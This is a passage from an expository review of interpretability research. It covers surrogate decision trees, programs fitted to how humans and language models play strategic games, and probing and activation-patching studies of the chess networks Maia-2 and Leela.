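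The trees are also hard to interpret because nobody knows what the 16 numbers stand for in the game, though they are closer to what the network uses than sprites would be. The first split in one tree, for example, is whether Feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Qian and colleagues asked 30 people with training in the field to work out which action a tree would choose. This measures whether people can follow the tree, which they could do easily even if it gave a false account of the network.

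*ReShap* (2026), a paper on a related method, compares the fidelity of several kinds of surrogate across games and training methods. It omits two results because the recorded games contained fewer than two distinct actions. In such a record, a tree that always predicts the same action has perfect fidelity, just as "always Top" does for a player who has played only game A.

### Outside the record

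A surrogate may also match a network in familiar situations and fail in new ones, even when the network handles them well. The clearest evidence comes from *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023). They simplified part of a network's internal activity instead of fitting a tree, but with the same aim of replacing a complicated system with one people can understand.

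Researchers trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They then simplified the numbers that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on patterns of nesting that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original had learned.

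Another simplification would instead have led an analyst to overestimate the original model. The original spreads its attention over several brackets, and Friedman and colleagues made it attend only to the one with the highest score. This simplified version agreed closely with the original except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. On those sequences, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

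Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested larger models, trained to complete Java code, on other programming languages. The gap was widest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. But there was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, where other clues in the text may have been enough. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the problem is worst when a model must use one feature precisely. The prediction rule in game B is such a case, because the right choice depends entirely on the opponent's payoffs.

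Bewley and colleagues found comparable failures with trees. They had written the policies themselves, so they knew the true rules. One policy, a tree with 39 final choices, drove cars in simulated traffic using six features, such as the distance to the next junction. They gave the tree-growing algorithm 308 candidate features, including those six, and recordings from five road layouts. Even heavily pruned trees predicted more than 90% of the policy's actions.

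Trees trained only on the smallest layout did badly on the others, while those trained on the largest did well, probably because the small layout offered too few arrangements of cars. A tree given the positions and speeds of nearby cars but no information about junctions was less accurate and often failed when it drove. Bewley and colleagues measured how well the trees predicted and drove, but not whether they had picked out the right six features from the 308. Checking this would have tested faithfulness directly, but it is possible only when someone already knows the rule.

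### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that nobody should rely on such surrogates for serious decisions. A surrogate that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which explanations to trust. If it agreed completely, Rudin adds, the original model would be unnecessary.

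A surrogate that agrees completely with the original model can still be useful to someone studying that model, as when a forest is converted into one readable tree. Rudin's other argument is that a surrogate may make nearly the same predictions as a model while using "completely different features". This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the two disagreeing.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But Rudin argues that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Race in ProPublica's model would then be like the border in games A and B. (A system that doesn't use race can still treat racial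 groups unequally, so this doesn't settle whether COMPAS is fair.) Rudin proposes calling surrogates like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Rudin thinks it is better to use a readable model from the start. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS does, and Rudin thinks readable models can usually compete when the data consist of meaningful features. In the study of human play, this would mean fitting a readable model directly to people's choices rather than to a network that imitates them, which would remove one of the two sets of errors. But a readable model can match people's choices without capturing their reasons just as easily as a network can.

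Readable models also don't always predict as well as black boxes. In four-in-a-row, the largest network predicted people's moves better than the search model did. Kuperwajs and colleagues then used that network to improve the search model. Rudin's argument allows this use, since she accepts black boxes as aids to discovery.

### What the trees are good for

Defenders of surrogate trees usually accept most of this. Bewley and Lawry call the study of a system purely from its behaviour "inherently limited", but think it can still help people check how a system performs. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, distinguish understanding the cause of a decision from being able to predict it. Their own trees are mainly for prediction. To build one, they simulate a policy many times from the present situation and arrange the results as a tree of possible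 future actions, each with its probability. Someone planning a vaccination campaign could then see where a recommended first step is likely to lead before approving it. For this purpose, the tree doesn't have to work as the policy does, as long as its forecasts are accurate.

Trees can also help find faults in a policy. *ORCAID* (2026) extracts rules from a policy and reflects them, so that a rule about something on the left becomes a rule about something on the right. It then overrides the policy with the reflected rule wherever that rule applies. If the score improves, the policy was handling those situations badly. The test can find a fault even if the original rule misdescribed the policy, because it relies only on the change in score.

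A tree can likewise suggest hypotheses about reasons. If a tree fitted to an imitation policy splits on the opponent's payoffs, researchers can change those payoffs and see whether the policy's choice changes. They can then make the same change for human players, which tests the hypothesis about people directly, even if the tree was wrong about the policy. Programs evolved to fit choices can suggest more complicated hypotheses than a tree can. With either method, the analyst has to supply the features, and if the true cause isn't among them, the surrogate will use whichever features correlate with it.

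## People and language models in the same games: programs fitted to their choices

A short computer program can express rules that a decision tree can't, such as keeping a running score for each move and giving older results less weight. In some recent studies, language models write such programs to fit the choices of people and of other language models. Researchers then compare the programs to see whether the players decide in the same way.

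Overall results are a poor guide to whether people and models choose their moves in the same way. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared people with six language models at rock-paper-scissors. In 36 of 90 human records and 63 of 126 model records, a player's next move depended on whether the last one had won, lost or tied. People and models also faced two simple bots. Against a bot that repeated a winning move and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats the one it had just played, people finished an average of 2.0 wins ahead and the models 4.5 ahead. Against a bot with a different rule, people finished 6.4 wins ahead and the models 6.4 behind, a reversal that would not have appeared in a test with only one of the bots.

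### Three hundred rounds against a bot

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and many more bots. Its human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices, mostly in a single game of 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. A win added three points and a loss subtracted one. Seven bots followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as going from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The other eight used statistics on the player's habits to predict the next move and played to beat it.

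Wang and colleagues then had four language models play 20 games against each bot, with instructions based on those given to people. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B.

People and models won far more often than chance against the simplest patterns, did worse as the patterns grew more complicated, and failed against the hardest one. The Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people overall, probably because they found the patterns sooner. By the end of a game, people who had found the pattern won about as often as these models. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on.

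### Evolving a program for each player

To explain these results, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps those that score well. They ran it separately on the people's choices and on each model's. Each run began with a program that gave rock, paper and scissors equal probability. Each new program took in the latest moves and points, updated its memory, and returned a probability for each possible next move. It could contain up to ten adjustable numbers, which the researchers fitted to the choices.

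AlphaEvolve scored the programs on fit and simplicity. The measure of fit is, in effect, the typical probability that a program gave to the move the player actually made, in games held back from the fitting. Guessing scores 0.333. The measure of complexity, called Halstead effort, counts the operators in the code (such as +) and the operands they act on:

effort = (η₁/2) × (N₂/η₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂)

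N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators and operands, and η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of distinct operators and operands. The expression a + b scores about 2.4, while a + b + a × b scores 28.

A longer program can usually fit a little better, so AlphaEvolve kept every program that no other program beat on both fit and simplicity. From these, Wang and colleagues chose the simplest one whose fit was within 0.005 of the best. Many programs of different complexity fitted each player about equally well, so this preference for simplicity strongly influenced which program they studied. Short code is easier to read, but a player's rule need not be short when written in Python.

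The best-fitting programs predicted every player better than a standard type of model from behavioural game theory and at least as well as a neural network. Prediction was still far from perfect. The simple program for Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored 0.491.

### What the programs keep track of

All five of the chosen programs have two main parts. One learns a value for each move from the points it has earned. The other forecasts the opponent's next move. The programs differ in the information each part uses:

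| Program fitted to | Learned values depend on | Forecast of the opponent depends on |
|---|---|---|
| People | Both players' previous moves | How often the opponent has played each move |
| GPT OSS 120B | Nothing but the move itself | How often the opponent has played each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Both players' previous moves | What usually follows the opponent's last move |
| GPT 5.1 | Both players' previous moves | What usually follows the opponent's last two moves |

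Wang and colleagues suggest that the three stronger models won more often because they forecast the opponent in more detail. Against a bot that cycles from rock to paper to scissors, counting its moves doesn't help, because it plays each a third of the time. A player who tracks what follows rock will see that it is usually paper, and so should choose scissors next.

But people also beat bots of this kind, and the human program reproduces their win rates well, which it can do through its learned values. If scissors has earned points after the opponent played rock, the program becomes more likely to choose scissors there, without forecasting paper. The code uses a running average of the opponent's past moves, which may cover many moves or little more than the latest one, depending on one of the fitted numbers. So the human program responds to earlier moves, although its forecast does not distinguish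 what usually follows each one.

A player might choose scissors because it has earned points in this position before, or because they expect the opponent to play paper. An experimenter could separate these reasons by announcing that rock now beats paper. A player who expected paper should switch to rock at once, while one who relied on past points would keep choosing scissors for a while.

Wang and colleagues also tested each program on the other players' choices, after refitting its adjustable numbers. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were almost interchangeable: their scores differed from the best by 0, 0.005 and 0.017 on the three sets of choices. This suggests that the difference between the forecasts for Gemini and GPT 5.1 matters little. The human program predicted each language model's choices less accurately than that model's own program did, and the models' programs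 predicted people's choices less accurately than the human program did. These results are stronger evidence of a difference between people and models than the table above, because they don't depend on how anyone interprets the code.

Wang and colleagues call the programs "mechanistic hypotheses" and do not claim that they show how the players decide. The simpler human forecast could have other explanations. The language models received a written record of the whole game before every move, while people had to remember it, so the difference may be in memory rather than strategy. The researchers also fitted one program to everyone, and the best program for a mixed group might be simpler than the best one for any single person. They acknowledge that their human program describes average behaviour, and they expect expert players to forecast in more detail.

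The third explanation is that the language model writing the programs tended to use ideas that were common in its training data. Its instructions described it as an expert in behavioural game theory and called for models of human behaviour. Among the programs AlphaEvolve kept for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly all used value learning, and most of the well-fitting ones predicted the opponent's play. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two ideas are important, but it may also partly reflect the training data of the model that wrote the programs.

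### Fitting levels of reasoning to language models

A more common approach is to start with the levels of reasoning from behavioural game theory and find the one that best fits a player's choices. Wang and colleagues place all their players at level 1, because every program predicts the opponent's moves from past moves and none accounts for the possibility that the opponent is also predicting the player's.

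A choice reveals a player's level of reasoning only if players at other levels would choose differently. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) show that a bargaining game used in earlier work doesn't meet this condition. Suppose two players each claim some of five identical items, and both get nothing if their claims total more than five. If a level-0 player claims three, a level-1 player responds by claiming the other two, and a level-2 player responds to that by claiming three, the same as level 0.

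Zhang and Sarkar designed games without this problem. In one, five players in a ring each choose a number from 1 to 20 and receive that many points. They get bonuses for being exactly 3 below the neighbour on one side or exactly 7 above the neighbour on the other. Starting from 20, successive levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Because the sequence sometimes jumps up by 7, a model can't find the answer just by subtracting 3 each time.

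Four language models played four games against opponents whose depth of reasoning ranged from level 0 to level 9. When the instructions described the opponent's depth of reasoning, the models usually replied at the right level. Their errors came from taking the wrong number of reasoning steps, not from choosing the wrong reply at any one step. When the models had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves, their accuracy fell sharply in some games.

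Fitting a level also requires an assumption about where the reasoning starts. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes under 360 combinations of settings. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If a level-0 player picks 50, level 1 picks 33.3 and level 2 picks 22.2. People's guesses average about 37 and spread across several levels, but each model's guesses clustered at one or two points. The largest model picked 44.44 almost every time. That is less than one step from 50, but exactly two steps from 100, since 100 × ⅔ × ⅔ = 44.44. We can't tell from the guess alone which starting point the model used, or whether it took any steps at all.

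Teo also had the models play ten rounds of a game in which four players decide how much to give to a common pot. When told how much the others were giving on average, the largest model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in that average, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 found in people. But over the ten rounds, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the average for every size of model rose slightly. Teo describes the models as fixed at one level, and says this is a claim about their behaviour, not their internal computation. The models are also much smaller than today's leading ones, and Teo cites other work in which more capable models do stop cooperating in the last round.

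### A forecast the player doesn't use

A player may also be able to forecast an opponent's choice without acting on the forecast, and a fitted level can miss this. Yang and colleagues fitted several rules to Jev, the model that mostly chose the option with the best average payoff in their games. The averaging rule predicted 77% of its choices and the prediction rule 65%. The averaging rule's better fit doesn't establish that Jev can't work out what a rational opponent will do.

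But when the researchers separately asked Jev to forecast the other player's choice, it was right in 90% of the misleading games, where the option with the best average is the wrong reply. Its own choices in those games were no better when its forecast was right (32% correct) than when it was wrong (35%). When the researchers added Jev's forecast to the description of the game, Jev chose correctly 94% of the time. When the forecast was wrong, Jev made the best reply to it in 24 of 26 trials.

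This intervention shows that a written forecast can cause Jev's choice. Without the intervention, Jev could often forecast correctly when asked, but the forecast was apparently not a reason for its choice. A rule fitted only to the original choices could not have shown this.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a similar prompt in a game between an employee, who decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer, who decides whether to inspect. The 67 people and seven groups of language-model players always played the employee, for 150 rounds, against an algorithm that adapted to their play. In one condition, a language model first predicted the employer's choice, and the best reply to that prediction became its own choice.

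When the procedure required GPT-4.1 to predict first, it earned an average of 27.8 points per round, which was not significantly different from people's earnings. Without this step, it earned 18.5, while GPT-5 earned about as much as people did.

Better forecasts don't explain all the gains. DeepSeek's earnings rose from 18.0 to 25.1 although its predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 14.2 to 22.4 with predictions worse than chance. The prediction step may have made their play less repetitive, which helps against an opponent that exploits habits. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking generally earned more.

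Sohail and colleagues found that people's choices best fitted a rule in which the player considers how their own moves will influence the opponent. This is deeper reasoning than in the program Wang and colleagues fitted to people's choices. The two studies used different games, opponents and methods. Sohail and colleagues compared four ready-made rules, including one with this kind of reasoning, while Wang and colleagues searched freely for programs and then preferred simple ones. The depth of reasoning a study finds may therefore depend partly on its method.

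### Recovering a known rule

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) points out that a search through millions of possible programs can produce different programs whose behaviour nobody can tell apart. This problem is old, but searching so many programs makes it worse. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, restrict the search by adding a step that rejects programs with an invalid structure and another that removes redundant parameters. These steps exclude some bad candidates, but they can't show that the remaining program is the right one.

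Researchers can check this with simulated players, because they chose the players' rule themselves. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) does so with a system called AutoCog, which starts with two theories, each with a working program. Language models design an experiment in which the theories predict different choices, collect the choices, compare them with the theories' simulated choices, and rewrite the theory that did worse. The cycle then repeats. AutoCog can therefore look for its own equivalent of game B, whereas AlphaEvolve was limited to the games already played.

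The task was to choose between two products using experts' ratings, as in the experiment that Binz and colleagues re-analysed with Centaur. The simulated players followed one of three well-known rules: rely on the best expert who prefers one product, count the favourable ratings, or add up the ratings weighted by each expert's reliability. AutoCog ran five times for each rule and never started with the correct one. Each run lasted five cycles and ended with two theories.

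Jagadish and colleagues compared these theories with the true rule on 24 pairs of products. The error in the table below is the average squared difference between the share of players who would choose a given product under the theory and the share under the true rule. Another language model rated how closely each theory's mechanism matched the true one, where 1 means the same decision rule and 0.5 a recognisable variant. In some runs, the researchers replaced some of the simulated choices with coin tosses.

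| Choices replaced by coin tosses | Average error | Similarity of mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.013 | 0.70 |
| Half | 0.011 | 0.60 |
| Three-quarters | 0.029 | 0.53 |

The starting theories had an average error of 0.066, so AutoCog came much closer to the true choices. It was less successful at finding the mechanism, even without noise. With half the choices random, its theories predicted the true rule's choices about as well as they did without noise, but their mechanisms were rated slightly less similar to the true one. That drop is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but we would expect it if several mechanisms fit the same choices.

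When the researchers counted only the better theory from each run, the error without noise was 0.0025, a result they call indistinguishable from the true rule. But they picked the better theory by comparing both with the true rule, which nobody could do in a study of real people.

The training data for AutoCog's language model probably included descriptions of all three rules, so Jagadish and colleagues also tried six less familiar ones. AutoCog found the exact mechanism in at least two of three runs for four of these: alternating between the options, repeating the same option, choosing at random, and "take-the-worst", a reversal of relying on the best expert. It did worse on players who used a single expert or went against the majority, with errors of 0.14 and 0.21. A theory that predicted an even split for every pair would have an error of at most 0.25. With 20 cycles instead of five, AutoCog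 found theories that produced choices similar to those of these players, but Jagadish and colleagues do not say that it found the players' mechanisms.

In these tests, researchers can check whether a good match reveals a player's rule by comparing the inferred rule with the real one. The results give some support to the view that well-chosen experiments narrow down the mechanism. Inferring people's rules is probably harder, since every simulated player in a run followed the same simple rule throughout.

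AutoCog then ran ten experiments with 250 people. Its best theory was that people raise each expert's reliability to some power and use the result as a weight. With a power of 0, all experts count equally. With a power of 1, an expert who is right 90% of the time counts 1.5 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time, and with a power of 10, about 58 times as much. In an older study that AutoCog had not used, the theory had an error of 0.038, compared with 0.054 for ordinary weighted addition.

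Jagadish and colleagues present this as a single mechanism that unifies the three well-known rules. It covers the choices those rules produce, but a person who stops after consulting the best expert can make the same choices as someone who weights the ratings very unequally and adds them up. A record of which ratings each person looked at might distinguish the two people, as it did for some of the rules in the payoff games.

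In another run, with ratings on a numerical scale, AutoCog proposed that a one-point advantage counts for more at the low end of the scale than at the high end. Jagadish and colleagues published their predictions, then tested this on new participants. When each product had a one-point advantage on a different expert's rating, people chose the one whose advantage was lower on the scale 58% of the time.

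The researchers also raised all the ratings by the same amount, leaving the differences between products unchanged. The share of people choosing the predicted product fell from 77.4% to 74.5%. The fall was significant in the planned one-sided test, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 6.1 percentage points, so the evidence is weak. If the effect is real, the level of the ratings affects people's choices. Even a real effect would not show that people convert each rating into a value with diminishing returns, as the program does, because someone who compared ratings by their ratios would show a similar effect.

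## What the insides of chess networks show

The programs and levels in these studies describe a player from the outside. With a network, researchers can also read the numbers it computes between the input and the choice, change some of them, and see whether the choice changes. Chess suits this work because a computer can label exact facts about a position, such as whether a rook is under attack.

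In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) carried out the most direct test on an imitation policy. They asked why Maia-2 chooses worse moves when its rating input is low. They looked for positions in which its preferred move is a blunder at the lowest rating but switches to the best move at some higher rating and stays there. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. More than a million positions met these conditions.

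At a low rating, the network might blunder this way because it fails to encode something about the position, such as a threat to a rook. Or it might encode the threat and still favour a move that doesn't address it.

### Reading chess concepts from Maia-2

To separate these explanations, Jiao and colleagues wrote rules that check any position for 172 concepts. Most are about whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others include pins, kings in danger and forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rating move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rating move did not.

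The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a network's internal activity. Maia-2 processes a position in two main blocks, and they summarised its activity after each block as 1,024 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the concept as present if the total is high enough. Training changes the probe's weights but not Maia-2's. Half the positions contained the concept, so guessing would be right half the time.

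Averaged over all the concepts, the probes were right 96% of the time, and accuracy hardly varied from the lowest rating to the highest. When Jiao and colleagues applied probes trained at the highest rating to activity from the lowest, the probes were still right about 93% of the time, so the network encodes the concepts in much the same form at both ratings.

The design of Maia-2 makes this less surprising. The part of the network that first extracts features of the board never receives the rating, which only affects how the two blocks combine those features. Each block also adds to the existing activity instead of replacing it, so a low rating can do little to erase information about a threat.

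### Getting a better move from the same activity

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that it could be used to find a better move. Maia-2's final layer turns the 1,024 numbers into a score for each move. Jiao and colleagues retrained only this layer, so its input stayed the same. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts that occurred often enough, training the layer to give the best move at every rating.

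They also tried changing the activity while keeping the original final layer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each concept, they amplified the features that best indicated its presence and passed the altered activity on through Maia-2, a technique called feature steering. As a control, they amplified randomly chosen features.

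The table gives the share of new positions in which the network's first choice was the best move.

| Rating | Original network | Random features | Concept features | Retrained final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

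Jiao and colleagues tested whether the retrained layer depended on having seen low-rating activity in training. When they trained it on activity from the highest rating alone, it still gave the best move 80.0% of the time below 1200. The layer had not simply become better at chess in general, either. When they used a layer trained for one concept on positions chosen for another, it did worse on average than the original network at every rating from 1200 up.

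That last result also suggests that 82.8% overstates how close the network was to playing well. In every position used to train and test a layer, the best move dealt with that layer's concept, whereas a player in a real game isn't told which concept the best move will deal with. A layer for threats to a piece on f3 could therefore learn to favour moves that save the piece, even when something else on the board matters more.

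Feature steering had a smaller effect but is better evidence about the network's reasons, because it strengthens one consideration and leaves the network's own way of choosing in place. At ratings where the network had not yet found the best move, it ignored the relevant concept 93.7% of the time without steering. Amplifying the concept's features lowered this to 48.6%, while amplifying random features lowered it only to 83.8%. The concept's features can therefore cause the choice, even though they usually had too little influence at low ratings.

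Jiao and colleagues conclude that the rating mainly changes how the network uses these concepts, not whether it encodes them. But all 172 concepts can be read from the current board, so a low rating might still remove something less visible, such as a plan several moves long.

### What the weak players knew

Jiao and colleagues compared Maia-2 with itself at different ratings, not with people. A weak player who leaves a rook under attack may not have noticed the attack. In four-in-a-row, a model had to overlook patterns at random to best predict people's moves, and people overlooked fewer patterns with practice. If chess players are similar, they make many of their blunders because they miss something relevant, whereas Maia-2 reproduces the blunder even though it encodes what the player missed.

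That would be a difference in mechanism, but nobody measured what the humans knew when they blundered. A concept can also be readable from a network's activity without the network noticing it as a person would. A detailed enough brain scan of the careless player might reveal the attacked rook too, since the player was looking at the board.

The network may also need the concept because it predicts the moves of many different players. Suppose 60% of players at some rating overlook a threat and 40% see it and respond. To give both groups' moves the right probabilities, the network has to encode the threat, even if every player who blundered was unaware of it. A fairer comparison would give people and Maia-2 the same positions and ask the people, straight after each move, which of their pieces were under attack.

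### Deeper layers at higher ratings

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, varied the rating in Maia-3 and measured which layers had the most effect on its moves. The version Litman used has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, the components that pass information between squares. Litman removed the output of one head at a time and recorded how much the score of a particular move changed. The average layer, weighted by these changes, is

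Σ (layer × change) / Σ change.

Suppose that removing the heads in layer 2 changes a move's score by a total of 3, and removing those in layer 6 changes it by 1. The average layer, weighted by these changes, is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4 = 3. If a higher rating raises the change from layer 6 to 3, the average becomes 4, even though removing the heads in layer 2 has the same effect as before.

Something similar happened for forks that attack the king and queen. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average layer rose by 0.88 for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces. One early head contributed about the same amount throughout, while two later heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks.

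Litman notes that this direction matches the finding by van Opheusden and colleagues that experienced players plan further ahead. But the two results may share only the word "depth", which refers to the number of future moves in the four-in-a-row model and to a stage of computation in Maia-3. Maia-3 uses all eight layers at every rating.

Litman's other results also count against the idea that later layers deal with later moves. If they did, the shift to deeper layers should be larger for a checkmate in three moves than for a checkmate in one. Compared with the best other move in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, and the uncertainties overlap. Blunders also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, as did quiet moves that neither attack nor capture anything. Looking for future moves in Maia-3's internal activity,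 as researchers have done with Leela, would be a better test of whether it plans.

### Future moves in Leela

Leela is built to win rather than to play like people, but its network still learns by a kind of imitation. It is trained to predict which moves a search program will prefer. Because that program looks ahead move by move, Leela is a useful test of whether a network that copies a procedure's choices learns anything like the procedure itself.

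Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network with the search program switched off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A player who looks ahead would move the knight because the rook can give checkmate two moves later.

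The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. To find out which squares matter, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability of the winning move.
2. They changed one detail of the position, such as removing a piece, so that the network no longer favoured that move, and ran it again.
3. They returned to the original puzzle but, at one layer, replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered position.
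4. They let the network finish and measured how far the winning move's probability fell.

A large fall means that the network's output depended on something in the original numbers for that square. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the altered square, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

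They also found an attention head that often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe correctly identified the third move's square 92% of the time. A probe trained on a network with random parameters did so only 15% of the time, which shows that the first probe was not working out the answer by itself.

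Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) also tested 609 puzzles with two good lines, whose first moves Leela gave almost equal probability. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as expected if each first move depends on where it leads. In longer puzzles, the fifth and seventh moves also had effects, though Cruz could read moves from the network less accurately the further ahead they were.

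Cruz found that the head identified by Jenner and colleagues matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, especially when checkmate follows. Other heads matter more in other kinds of puzzle. But the network seemed to process the same patterns of moves similarly whether they came early or late in the line. This is some evidence of a reusable method, although a much more specialised one than the search program's.

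### Planning or long patterns

Sceptics reply that Leela may have learned to recognise patterns several moves long, for example that a knight can reach g6, a pawn must capture it, and a rook can then reach h4. A network that had stored this pattern would also depend on information about h4, so patching would give the same result. Unusual positions should help distinguish the two explanations, because a general method of looking ahead would still work there and stored patterns might not.

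One sceptic tried this with 1,895 composed chess problems, which are unlike positions from ordinary games. Each had only one winning move, and Leela's network chose it slightly more than half the time. The network also estimates its chance of winning. This estimate was about 40% for the checkmates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30% for those it failed to solve. A person who had found the mate would be nearly certain of winning. The network also solved long mates more often than short ones, whereas people find long ones harder.

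Defenders of look-ahead answer that these problems are so hard that the network often gets the first move right because that move looks natural. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by discarding the puzzles that the weaker network could solve. The sceptic's test is therefore good evidence that Leela can find winning moves without seeing why they win, but it doesn't show that Leela never looks ahead. Both sides find it plausible that stored patterns account for most of Leela's play. Cruz also accepts that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

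The dispute matters more for strong equivalence than for shared reasons. On either account, the rook's access to h4 is part of what causes the knight move, and a strong human player would probably explain the move the same way. The open question is whether Leela gets from the rook's access to the knight move by a procedure that resembles the player's.

These findings may not hold for imitation policies, but testing this should be practical. Monroe and colleagues used the same design, Chessformer, for Maia-3 and for newer versions of Leela. Running the patching experiments on both would help show whether learning from human games also produces look-ahead and, if so, whether it appears only at high ratings.

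### Solutions that the network discards

A network may look ahead successfully and still not choose the move it found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the last stage of Leela's network to the activity at earlier layers to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Nearly half had solutions ending in checkmate.

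The look-ahead mechanism seemed to work normally in these puzzles. Patching the third move's square still lowered the probability of the winning move, and probes identified the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. But 87% of the discarded solutions involved a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had missed before and miss 129 that it had solved.

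In these puzzles, the search program the network learns from would have put 93% of its weight on the winning move. So the network had acquired something like the program's look-ahead, but also a tendency to favour safe moves that could override it. A high rate of agreement with the program's choices would not have shown how the network combined the two.

Similarly, the model Jev could forecast an opponent's choice without acting on the forecast. Leela's look-ahead, however, did affect the probability of the winning move, so it is more accurate to say that other factors outweighed it than that the network did not use it.

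*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example from a newer version of Leela. White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. When the researchers switched off a feature that represents White's pawn on g2, which seems unrelated to the mate, the probability of the queen move rose to 90.6%. They traced the original low probability to the network giving too much weight to defence. An observer who saw only the pawn capture might have concluded that the network had not detected the mate.

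### When several mechanisms fit

Probes can find information that has no demonstrated effect on a network's choice of move. Cruz's probes could identify the opponent's replies to some extent, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect on Leela's move. The information might affect the move in a way that patching misses, or the network might not use it.

An intervention is stronger evidence, but its result can depend on what replaces the neurons' original activity. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons in a small language model that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost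 no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on that roughly constant signal, but there was no sign that the neurons encoded anything about a particular city.

This caution applies more to Litman's experiment, which removed each head's output completely, than to activation patching, which uses activity from a similar position. Some of the heads Litman found important might supply a constant signal instead of information about the fork.

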